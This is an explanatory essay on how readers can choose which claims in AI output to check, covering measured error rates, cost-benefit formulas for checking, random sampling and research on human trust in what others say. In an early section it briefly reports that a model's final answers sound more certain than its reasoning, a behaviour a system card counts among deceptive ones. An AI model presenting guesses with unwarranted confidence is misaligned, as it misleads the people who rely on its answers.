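# Can people target their checking of AI output at the claims that matter?

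## Why does checking AI output have to be selective?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a huge amount of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results run on these models. Many of these tools search the web before they answer. The model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so an invented date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

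Training adds to the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, partly blames the tests developers use to rank their models. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. A model's final answer can also sound more certain than the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its model GPT-5.2, lists this overconfidence among several kinds of deceptive behaviour, which together appeared in 1.6% of real traffic.

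An AI answer of a few paragraphs contains many claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Researchers who audit AI text start by separating these claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split compound sentences into single facts and replaced pronouns with names, so that each claim made sense alone. One such claim was "Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon". The pages Google cited describe a loop around the Moon with no orbit, so the claim is wrong even if the rest of the summary is right. Google's summaries contained about 13 claims each. Longer documents contain far more. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, counted 48 to 63 claims, depending on the AI system, in memos of roughly a thousand words.

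### What a check costs

Checking a claim means gathering evidence about it beyond reading it. Rereading an answer for plausibility takes seconds and can catch a claim that clashes with something the reader already knows, but it isn't a check because it adds no new evidence. Rereading also won't reveal a silent error, one with no visible sign that anything is wrong. In one memo on the retailer Home Depot that Luo and colleagues examined, the AI wrote in three separate sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth. Nothing in the memo looks wrong, but the earnings release gives the figure as 0.8%.

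The easiest real check is usually to open a cited source. This takes a click and some reading, but the median Google summary cites eight sources, and the relevant passage may be in any of them. Reputable sources need checking too, since Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims matched them.

Searching independently takes more work because the reader first has to find the evidence. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that verifying prose takes a lot of work for people and AI systems alike, and cites a benchmark of scientific claims that became substantially harder once the evidence had to come from an open collection of papers. Asking the AI the same question again is quick, but the result is hard to interpret. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan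 (2026) sent 10,000 questions to Reddit's AI search three times each and traced most of the variation between runs to which posts the system retrieved. A changed answer may therefore mean only that the system drew on different posts.

Some claims allow firmer checks. For example, anyone with the two inputs can recalculate a growth rate in a minute. Running the code or repeating the experiment tends to give the strongest evidence but also to cost the most. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI tool that checks the claims in research papers. Its model calls cost $3.20 a paper on average, and the total was $14.40 for papers where it also completed an experiment.

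Human time is the larger burden. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked data-driven articles with the help of software. The average session lasted 24.3 minutes and produced six verdicts, or about four minutes a claim, including everything else they did in the session. At that rate, fully checking one Google summary would take around 50 minutes, and an investment memo three to four hours. These estimates are rough, since some claims take ten seconds to check. Better tools can reduce the time a good deal. Graduate students reviewing papers for *FactReview* spent 95.6 minutes a paper unaided and found 5.6 of the known issues. With the tool, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. That is still a long time to spend checking AI output that was meant to save time.

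### How often the claims are wrong

Luo and colleagues studied 1,440 memos written by four AI agents. An automatic verifier compared the memos' 77,272 claims with the company filings the agents had worked from, and marked between 1.17% and 1.77% of each agent's claims as contradicted. Human reviewers upheld 188 of 200 such verdicts. It is less clear how many errors the verifier missed, because the paper still has placeholders for the results of its audit of "verified" claims. The rate was a little higher in Google's summaries, where the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of 98,020 claims and conflicted with each other on a further 1.4%.

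AI error rates are falling. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims in real conversations were wrong for the reasoning version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting a rate under 1% for GPT-5.2 with web browsing in five fields, including law, finance and news. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a further cut of roughly 60%, relative to the previous default model, on prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors again on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. The last two comparisons don't give everyday error rates because the prompts were hard by design.

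Averages like these depend heavily on what people ask. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about the day's news in February 2026. The best got about one question in 23 wrong and GPT-5 about one in seven. Without answer options, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17% on average. When a question contained a subtle false premise, models that had scored 88 to 96% fell to between 19 and 70%. A user whose question includes a misremembered detail is therefore much more likely to get a wrong answer than the headline figures suggest.

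Many other claims have been neither confirmed nor shown to be false. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models write an encyclopedia without web search and audited 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. In a random sample of articles by GPT-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The encyclopedia grew from a single article by following links, and its subjects became more obscure with each step. The share of unsettled claims rose from 4% one link out to 43% six links out, while the contradicted share never rose above 2%. If anything, the automatic judge that checked the claims marked too many as false. In *LLMpedia*, the longer paper that sets out the method (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts and found 24 contradicted claims where the judge had found 33.

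Unsettled claims may still be true. On the audited page about the annual meeting of a linguistics society, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and didn't address the other six, but a wider set of websites supported five of those six. Still, errors among unsettled claims are the hardest to catch, and such claims can matter a great deal. Luo and colleagues found that statements about events after a memo's reporting period were often at risk of being marked "unverified" because no sentence in the filings contradicted them, even when the memo's entire outlook depended on them.

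### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Low error rates per claim add up over a document. If each of *n* claims independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 50 claims and an error rate of 1.2%, that is about 45%. Luo and colleagues found at least one contradicted claim in 37 to 41% of memos, which is lower than the formula gives because errors cluster. Errors clustered most in the memos by OpenAI's agent Codex. If errors were independent, Codex's error rate and claim count would put a mistake in about 68% of its memos. The actual share was 37%, and those memos averaged three errors each. Someone who finds one mistake in such a memo has good reason to look for more.

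So a memo can deserve checking even though hardly any single claim in it does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of when checking is worthwhile. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. An existing error takes *κ* minutes on average to find and *R* minutes to repair, while missing it adds *c* minutes of work later. The first minute of checking has roughly a *q*/*κ* chance of finding the error, which would save *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if *q* is greater than *κ*/(*c* − *R*). If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to clean up after, the threshold is 0.85% per draft, far below a 40% chance of an error per memo.

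Yet the rarer the errors, the less likely each check is to find one. When 12.9% of claims were wrong, as with GPT-4o, a reader checking at random needed about eight checks to find an error, or half an hour at four minutes each. At 1.5%, it takes about 67 checks and more than four hours. If a memo has 50 claims and one error, five random checks will find it one time in ten. The checker also gets almost no feedback. At a 1.5% error rate, twenty checks in a row find nothing about three times in four, which makes checking seem unnecessary. But by Lijo's calculation, someone who wanted 95% confidence that drafts were below the 0.85% threshold would have to audit 352 of them and find no errors.

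All this assumes a reader with no idea where to look. People can in principle do better by targeting their few checks where they are most useful, above all at load-bearing claims, which would change the conclusion or the decision if they were false.

### Three ways for checking to fail

Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask the same model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

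The six-minute analyst has not checked at all. A colleague might spend half an hour checking the wrong claims, confirming executives' names and fiscal-year dates while missing a wrong revenue figure. Another might choose the right claim, the revenue figure, and open the right filing, but compare the number with the wrong column, taking the year to date for the quarter. This is an easy mistake to make. The verifier that Luo and colleagues built had to confirm that company, period, definition, accounting basis and units all agreed before it could count a match. Some of the AI errors they describe, such as swapping two adjacent rows of a table or treating operating cash flow as free cash flow, leave a number in the memo that does appear in the filing, so a hurried reader will find it there and mark it correct.

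These failures call for different remedies. A reminder to verify might help the six-minute analyst but would do nothing for the one reading the wrong column. Yet they all lead to the same outcome, accepting wrong AI output, which is usually called overreliance. A study that measures only how often this happens cannot show which failure caused it. It also misses people who check nothing and happen to receive a correct answer.

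Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A well-calibrated person is right about nine in ten of the claims they hold with 90% confidence, and the same standard applies to an AI model that reports how sure it is. Poor calibration distorts how much people check. In Lijo's model, when errors are common enough to justify checking, a worker who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses about 33 minutes once missed errors are counted. A small experiment showed the same pattern, but its reviewer was an AI system, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

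A reader can be well calibrated about a document as a whole and still not know which claims to check. They may know that 98 or 99 claims in a hundred are right but have no idea which ones are wrong.

People faced this difficulty long before chatbots, because most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Psychologists have names for the abilities involved. Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental capacities people use to guard against misinformation from others. Selective trust is the preference for some informants over others, based on cues such as past accuracy. Source monitoring is working out where a remembered piece of information came from. With AI output, it affects whether people still remember a week later that they never checked a claim.

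## What makes a claim matter, and what is a check on it worth?

Someone who knows that one or two claims in a hundred are wrong still has to decide which claims to check. They could check the ones most likely to be wrong or the ones that would do the most harm if wrong, and these are often different claims.

Suppose a charity has to replace the lift in its building and asks a chatbot to compare two models. The answer contains 40 claims. It recommends lift A because both lifts cost the same to buy, but A's service plan costs £3,000 a year and B's £4,000. It also mentions that A's manufacturer dates from 1786, which looks odd for a lift maker. The charity plans to keep the lift for ten years and to mention the manufacturer's history in its newsletter.

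If the date is false, the newsletter has to print a correction, but A is still the better lift. If A's service plan really costs £6,000 a year, the charity should buy B. So the choice of lift depends on the service price but not on the date. The test is to suppose the claim is false, keep everything else the same, and see whether the conclusion or decision changes. For numbers, the size of the error also matters. If A's plan really cost £3,200, A would still be cheaper, so the charity only needs to worry about errors of more than £1,000.

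### Where the term comes from

The idea of a load-bearing assumption comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, a US research institute, developed while helping the Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both important and vulnerable. They then choose warning signs to watch for, actions that might keep each assumption true, and preparations in case it fails.

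An assumption is important in this method if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in the plan. One Army plan assumed that American troops would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so this assumption wasn't important in RAND's sense, even though the Army had spent a lot of money and effort preparing to fight with those forces. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would work well. That assumption was important, because the whole concept would be in trouble if they didn't. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

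An assumption's vulnerability is separate from whether it is load-bearing. Dewar illustrates this with a plan for a romantic dinner. The plan fails if the other person is busy that evening, so the assumption that they are free is load-bearing. It is also very vulnerable for a first date, but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. The assumptions most likely to cause nasty surprises are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

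The method needs some adjustment to fit AI output. *A taxonomy of assumptions* (Dewar, 2002) defines a planning assumption as a judgment about the future, and planners call an assumption vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it in time to affect the plan. Most claims in an AI answer are already true or false, so a vulnerable claim is one with a substantial chance of being false. The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar admits that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count, and the 1993 report evaluates it mainly by whether planners find it useful. But the distinction doesn't depend on how well the Army's plans turned out.

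### Prominent, suspicious and newsworthy claims

Readers have several other reasons to single out a claim, which are easy to confuse with its being load-bearing. One is prominence, which is a reasonable clue because writers tend to put important things first. But the lift's service price could just as well be in the third row of a table.

A claim can also be central to the question without being prominent. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took AI answers to 6,733 queries and had a language model falsify the most important piece of information in each. For example, an answer about Geronimo's tribe was changed to call him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. A standard accuracy score, which measures the share of claims that are correct, fell by only about 5 to 7%. This was expected, since only one claim had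 changed and answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 on average. The researchers' own scores, which count only the claims a model labels "vital" to the query (about four of those 22), detected the errors more reliably.

Suspiciousness is closer to vulnerability. The date 1786 looks wrong, which is some evidence that it is wrong, but a claim can look wrong whether or not anything depends on it.

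Professional fact-checkers use the term "check-worthiness", and researchers have built many programs to detect it. It has no generally accepted definition, as *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) points out, but most definitions refer to the public. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) sorted sentences from US presidential debates by whether the general public would want to know if they were true. A claim that an opponent voted against tax cuts 127 times qualified, but "I am a son of a Methodist minister" did not. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses much the same standard. *MultiCW* (2026) counts a claim as check-worthy if it is significant for society, controversial, likely to influence people or made by someone with wide influence.

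By any of these standards, the service price of a lift isn't worth checking, but the charity should care about it more than about anything a politician said that week. The claim about the minister's son would matter a lot to someone writing a biography of the candidate. Check-worthiness is a sensible guide for a newspaper, which checks claims for all its readers at once, but whether a claim is load-bearing depends on who is using it and what they are deciding.

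### Hard cases for the test

The test gives a misleading answer when either of two claims is enough to support a decision. Suppose the chatbot rules out a third lift, C, because it is too wide for the shaft and because its maker no longer sells spare parts. If the width is wrong, the lack of parts still rules C out, and vice versa. Tested one at a time, neither claim is load-bearing, even though the decision rests on them. Applying the test to groups of claims fixes this. The pair is load-bearing because the decision would change if both claims were false.

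Two sufficient reasons are safer than one, but how much safer depends on where they came from. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, both are false only 1% of the time. If the chatbot took both from the same outdated product page, the chance that both are false could be close to 10%, almost the same as the risk of relying on one.

In a chain, by contrast, the conclusion depends on every claim. Suppose the charity can afford a lift only with a grant, and the answer includes the claims that charities qualify, that lift A meets the required standard and that the scheme is still open. A conclusion that needs a claim can't be more probable than that claim. If each of the three has an independent 5% chance of being false, there is a 14% chance that at least one is false. Confirming one of them beyond doubt lowers this only to just under 10%. Since the plan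 fails if any one claim is false, the stakes are the same for each, and it makes sense to start with the claim most likely to be false or easiest to check.

Listing the premises behind a conclusion can also make a reader doubt it too much. The short guide *flag the load bearing premises*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, recommends pointing out the premises an argument needs but warns about the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who splits a conclusion into enough steps, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them can make almost anything look unlikely. But often the steps aren't independent, or the conclusion could be reached another way. A list of premises helps a reader decide what to check, but a longer list doesn't by itself make the conclusion less likely.

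A decision can rest partly on assumptions that the text doesn't state. The comparison of the lifts assumes that both service plans cover the same repairs. If A's plan excludes parts, the £1,000 saving may not exist, even if every sentence in the answer is true. In Dewar's dinner plan, the unstated assumption is that the guest likes seafood. The test works on such an assumption once someone has stated it, but it doesn't help anyone find it.

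RAND's planners found that implicit assumptions were the hardest to identify and probably the most valuable. They listed 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept for future operations, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the examples they published, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for the choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true of the world for each to be the right one, a question that also works for an AI's recommendation.

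The last difficulty is that someone may use an answer for a decision that the query gave no sign of. Suppose the charity posts the comparison on its website, and a visitor reads there that the lift's cabin is 80 centimetres wide and buys a wheelchair to fit. The width was a passing detail in an answer about running costs, but the visitor's purchase depends on it. This limits what labels such as those of Wanner and colleagues can do, since they rate importance by the query. A query often indicates what the person wants to decide, but not always, and answers get forwarded and reused.

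### What a check is worth

A load-bearing claim isn't always worth checking. The claim may be almost certainly true, or checking may cost more than a mistake would. Four quantities settle the matter:

- *p*, the chance that the claim is false
- *d*, the chance that the check reveals this if it is false
- *L*, the loss that the reader avoids by finding out in time
- *c*, the cost of the check

The claim is false and the check reveals it with probability *p* × *d*, and in that case the reader saves *L*. The reader pays *c* either way. On average, then, the check is worth

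*p* × *d* × *L* − *c*.

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, the most that someone should pay to learn something before deciding. *L* is the saving after any repair costs, as in Lijo's model of checking. If no result of the check would change what the reader does, *L* is zero and the check is a waste of time, however doubtful the claim.

A wrong date would cost the charity about £50 to correct, while a wrong service price would mean overpaying by £2,000 a year for ten years. Staff can look up the date in five minutes and establish the price in fifteen, so at £1 a minute the checks cost £5 and £15.

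| Claim | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking date | 0.20 | 0.95 | £50 | £5 | £4.50 |
| Plain-looking price | 0.03 | 0.90 | £20,000 | £15 | £525 |

Although the date is nearly seven times as likely as the price to be false, checking the price is worth more than a hundred times as much (£525, against £4.50 for the date). Both checks are worth doing if there is time, but someone who follows up only what looks odd will check the date and leave the price unchecked.

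The numbers are invented, and in practice *p* is the hardest to know. A value of 0.03 is close to the 2.7% of claims in Google's AI summaries that the cited pages contradicted, but *p* for any single claim could be very different. *L* is easier, because people usually know more about their own decisions than about an AI's error rate. When *L* is large, a rough idea of *p* is enough. Checking the price is worthwhile if *p* is above about 1 in 1,200, whereas checking the date is worthwhile only if *p* is above roughly 10%.

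Where errors are frequent, it is safer to overestimate their rate than to underestimate it. In Lijo's model, the worker who underestimated the error rate tenfold lost about 33 minutes a task, but would have lost only about seven by overestimating it tenfold. The 33-minute loss applies only when the error rate is more than ten times the threshold at which checking becomes worth the time. At an error rate of 2% per draft, not far above the threshold of 0.85%, underestimating wastes about two and a half minutes, which is less than overestimating does.

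Suspicion still matters because it raises *p*, which the formula multiplies by the stakes. If the service price looked as odd as the date, *p* might be 0.20 and the check would be worth £3,585.

### Better and worse checks

*d* depends on whether the check is diagnostic, meaning that its result would differ if the claim were false. When the hurried reader compares a quarterly figure with the year-to-date column, *d* is near zero for that kind of error, so the check is worth about −*c*. It may do further harm by making the reader more confident.

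A check can also raise a false alarm. If it rejects a true claim with probability *a*, and acting on that mistake costs *F*, the value of the check falls by (1 − *p*) × *a* × *F*. This matters most when *p* is small, because then almost all the claims are true. If the charity wrongly rejected lift A's price, it would buy B and pay £10,000 more over ten years. A 5% false-alarm rate would therefore cut the value of checking from £525 to £40. The obvious precaution is to check again before acting on a surprising result.

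More thorough checks usually cost more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who delegate tasks to AI, assumes that a little effort catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking requires independent recalculation or an expert. It therefore helps to consider each step up separately. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for chains of AI agents, in which each agent works on the output of the one before. A stronger check is worth making if its extra cost is less than the loss from an error, times the chance that there is an error, times the extra chance of catching it. Suppose that getting a written quote for the service plan costs the charity another £25 in staff time and raises *d* from 0.90 to 0.99. The improvement is worth 0.03 × 0.09 × £20,000, or £54, so the quote is worth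 getting. Raising *d* from 0.95 to 1 for the date would be worth 50p.

The same model includes errors that arise after the check. Even a perfect check of the inputs has limited value if most mistakes come from later steps. For example, confirming both service prices won't catch a mistake in adding up the ten-year totals.

Time spent on a single claim has diminishing returns too. Lijo borrows a curve from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, the first five minutes of checking find it 63% of the time. The next five add 23 percentage points, and the five after that only nine. Given this curve, the best plan is to check each claim until another minute would save less than it costs. With the charity's figures for *p* and *L*, that means about 24 minutes on the price and three and a half on the date. The expected loss from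 the price is 60 times as large but warrants only about seven times as much checking time, so people can spend too long checking even the most important claim.

### What random checks can find

Someone who can't tell which claims matter might simply pick a few at random. The chance of finding an error this way follows from a short calculation. Suppose that two of the charity's 40 claims are false and it checks five. The first check misses both errors with probability 38/40. If it does, 39 claims are left, 37 of them true, so the second misses with probability 37/39, and so on. All five miss with probability

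38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 ≈ 0.76.

So the charity finds at least one error about 24% of the time. In general, if *f* of *n* claims are false, *b* random checks miss every error with probability C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*), where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this formula to ask how much a reader should trust a document after a few checks have found nothing wrong. They call the answer the "Predictive Value of Pass". It is the probability that a document contains no false claims, given that it passed. If *r* is the probability before checking, and a bad document passes with probability *q*, Bayes' rule gives

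*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*).

Suppose half of all answers like the charity's contain two false claims and the rest contain none. If this answer passes five checks, the probability that it has no false claims rises only from 50% to 57%.

A pass is worth less when the same number of errors is spread over a longer document. With two false claims and five checks, Bańka and Chudziak calculate that a pass is worth about 82% for a document of ten claims but only 53% for one of 80. The share of bad documents that pass rises from 22% to 88%. So adding true but irrelevant claims to a flawed answer makes it more likely to pass and makes the pass less informative. Keeping a pass worth at least 80% takes five checks for ten claims and 40 for 80. Keeping it worth at least 90% takes seven and 53. The problem is much milder if the number of errors grows with the length of the document. When a fifth of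 the claims are false, the worth of a pass falls only from 82% for ten claims to 76% for 80. Long texts with few errors are therefore the difficult case, and AI output increasingly fits that description.

The researchers also tested these predictions on artificial documents assembled from two large collections of claims that people had already marked as supported or not. The results matched the formula closely, but this mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulation drew claims at random and always judged them correctly, just as the formula assumes. No AI wrote the documents, and no people checked them. The researchers mention unequal importance and correlated errors as complications they didn't test.

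### When errors come together

Correlated errors make faulty documents easier to catch with random checks, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer documents and each faulty one contains more of them. In a document with 50 claims, five random checks find a lone error 10% of the time. If there are three errors, as in the average faulty Codex memo, they find at least one 28% of the time. Finding an error also raises *p* for the other claims in the document, so a check can be worth more than the formula suggests.

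It is less clear how far one error predicts the next. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small open models 600 long questions, each calling for five facts. After three wrong facts in a row, accuracy on the next one fell from 45% to 24%, and after four correct facts it rose from 30% to 57%. This looks as if one error makes another more likely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found little sign of that in biographies by GPT-4o. The correlation between neighbouring errors was only about 0.1, and it vanished for claims further apart. When the researchers put a false statement into the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue, the accuracy of the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%.

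The two results may be compatible. Half the questions put to the small models were about obscure subjects, where a model is likely to get several facts wrong because it knows little about them. Zhao and colleagues' correlation leaves out such differences between subjects, since it compares each claim with the average for its own biography. If this explanation is right, errors cluster mainly because some subjects are harder for the model, not because one mistake leads to another. A reader who finds an error should then check other claims about the same subject or from the same source, whether they come before or after it. Both studies used models that are now old, so the sizes of the effects may have changed.

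Agreement between AI agents is also weaker evidence when they share sources. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question and a verifier that can review about a quarter of the verdicts. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases they all rely on the same misleading evidence. If that evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, the best policy is to review the closest votes, which cuts the overall error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for random reviews. If it makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, reviewing the closest votes leaves an error rate of 10.0%, which is worse than the 9.4% from random reviews. The best policy is then to review unanimous verdicts first, 24% of which are wrong, and this lowers the error rate to 6.7%.

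These figures come from a calculation with assumed error rates, so they don't measure how often real agents are unanimously wrong. They do show that looking for disagreement can be the wrong way to choose what to check. The verifier's sources also matter. If the bad evidence always misleads the verifier too, reviewing every verdict gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than reviewing none. Someone has much the same problem if they check a lift's service price by asking a second chatbot that reads the same outdated page.

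### When only a few claims matter

Unequal importance changes the results more than correlation does. Suppose the charity's two false claims are the date and the price. Five random checks of the 40 claims find at least one error 24% of the time, but they include the price only 12.5% of the time. In nearly half of the cases where the checks find an error, they find only the date, so the charity corrects its newsletter but still buys the wrong lift. Checking the price directly saves £540 on average before costs. Including it in a random five saves an eighth of that, £67.50, and requires four other checks.

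The Predictive Value of Pass has the same weakness, because it treats a document with any false claim as unreliable. The charity only needs to know whether any claim that affects its choice of lift is false. If there are five such claims and it checks them all properly, errors in the other 35 won't change the choice. A longer answer therefore needs more checking only if the extra claims matter to the decision. This is the main advantage of targeting over random checking, though targeting doesn't cover assumptions that the answer leaves unstated.

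Targeting can help the charity even if it can't identify the claims that matter perfectly. Suppose it lists ten claims that might matter and checks five of them at random. If the price is on the list, it has a 50% chance of being checked. If the price has only a 50% chance of being on the list, the overall chance is 25%, still twice that of purely random checks. Targeting can also do worse than random checking. If the charity checks the five claims that look strangest and the price looks ordinary, it will miss the error that costs £20,000.

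## What do people watch for when deciding whom and what to believe?

Checking whatever looks odd is natural, and in ordinary conversation it often works. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) offers the best-known explanation of this habit, arguing that epistemic vigilance probably evolved alongside human communication.

Their argument starts from the observation that people gain a great deal by believing each other, but speakers sometimes do better by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. People still talk and listen constantly, so listeners must be adjusting their trust well enough to benefit on average.

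People can be vigilant in this sense without being distrustful. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also track where others are heading and pay closer attention when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive. They usually do this without noticing.

### Judging the speaker and judging the message

Vigilance towards the source means judging whether the speaker is reliable. A reliable informant has true information on the topic (competence) and is willing to share it (benevolence). Both depend on the situation. A friend who knows a lot about Japanese prints may be a good guide to them except when she is selling one. Keeping track of this takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the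 trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings were close to those people gave with no time limit (a correlation of 0.73). The experiment didn't test whether the ratings were accurate.

Vigilance towards the content means checking the message against what you already believe. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, and you may notice that one of them conflicts with it. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little effort because understanding the sentence has already brought the relevant beliefs to mind. For the same reason, the check is narrow, and you won't notice anything wrong if you know something that contradicts Lucy but don't think of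 it as she speaks.

Vigilance takes effort, so people also apply very little of it to information that doesn't matter to them. Sperber and colleagues use this point to challenge a well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues. Participants read statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it as true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which seemed to show that people believe statements before they question them. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative even if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

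### How much do people really monitor?

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian accepts that people are on the lookout for deception but doubts that they catch much of it. In *The evolution of testimony* (2013), he cites research on lie detection, where people tell truths from lies about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They often rely on the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away, but of 46 studies that tested this, 35 found no relationship, five found that liars look away more, and six found that truth-tellers do. He had gone further in *In defence of gullibility* (2010), arguing that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly.

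Michaelian borrows an explanation from Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, for why people do slightly better than chance at telling truths from lies. A few liars are so obvious that almost everyone catches them, and the rest show no sign of lying. If people believed everyone except the obvious liars, they would judge all the truths correctly. With equal numbers of truths and lies, they could then reach 54% accuracy by catching only 8% of the lies.

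In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people normally believe what they hear without considering that it might be false. They start to doubt only when something triggers suspicion, such as a motive to lie or a warning from someone else. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the website IAI, he adds that assessing every piece of incoming information would be an unthinkable burden. In his first experiment, even participants he had made suspicious leaned towards believing, and he has never found people leaning the other way in his own data. He once put this down to lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, because most people are honest most of the time.

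The same default looks successful with AI output. If 1.5% of an AI's claims are wrong, someone who believes all of them is right 98.5% of the time but catches none of the errors.

Sperber and colleagues had already objected that default trust still requires a kind of vigilance, because people who become critical only when circumstances call for it need some way of noticing those circumstances. Michaelian answers that the attention needed to understand someone is enough to notice that they are behaving strangely. In his view, communication stays reliable mainly because people rarely lie, and they rarely lie because lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, makes most people uncomfortable, and damages the liar's reputation if others find out.

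Sperber (2013) replies in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that this honesty is largely an effect of listeners' vigilance. He and Michaelian disagree partly about what counts as vigilance. People often discover a lie later, from physical evidence or a third party, and Michaelian treats this as ordinary sensitivity to evidence, not vigilance. If later discovery does count, vigilance explains much more of people's honesty.

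Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, also argues that people are vigilant about what they are told, citing experimental evidence that they evaluate messages carefully and tend to reject those that clash with their beliefs. People can do this and still be poor at detecting lies, since a listener can doubt an implausible statement without knowing whether the speaker is lying.

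Michaelian's argument also covers only honesty. He leaves open how well people judge competence, though he suspects this matters little because most people are competent. With AI, errors of competence are the main concern, and the 54% figure is weak evidence of how well readers spot them.

The dispute matters less for silent errors. Sperber and colleagues hold that doubt about a message comes from beliefs the message brings to mind. Michaelian holds that it comes from something odd that people notice with ordinary attention, and Levine that it comes from a trigger. A wrong figure that looks ordinary, on a subject the reader knows nothing about, provides none of these.

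### How children choose between informants

Developmental psychologists have studied vigilance towards the source by testing whom young children prefer to learn from. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named things correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The children could then learn the names of unfamiliar objects from either person. Those who could consistently say which person was reliable or unreliable preferred the reliable person's names, while the others showed no preference.

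Most informants are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, asked what children keep track of. A child might trust anyone who has ever been right, distrust anyone who has ever been wrong, or compare how often each person makes mistakes. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers showed children films of two women naming four familiar objects, such as a spoon or a shoe. The women then gave conflicting made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", to objects the children didn't know.

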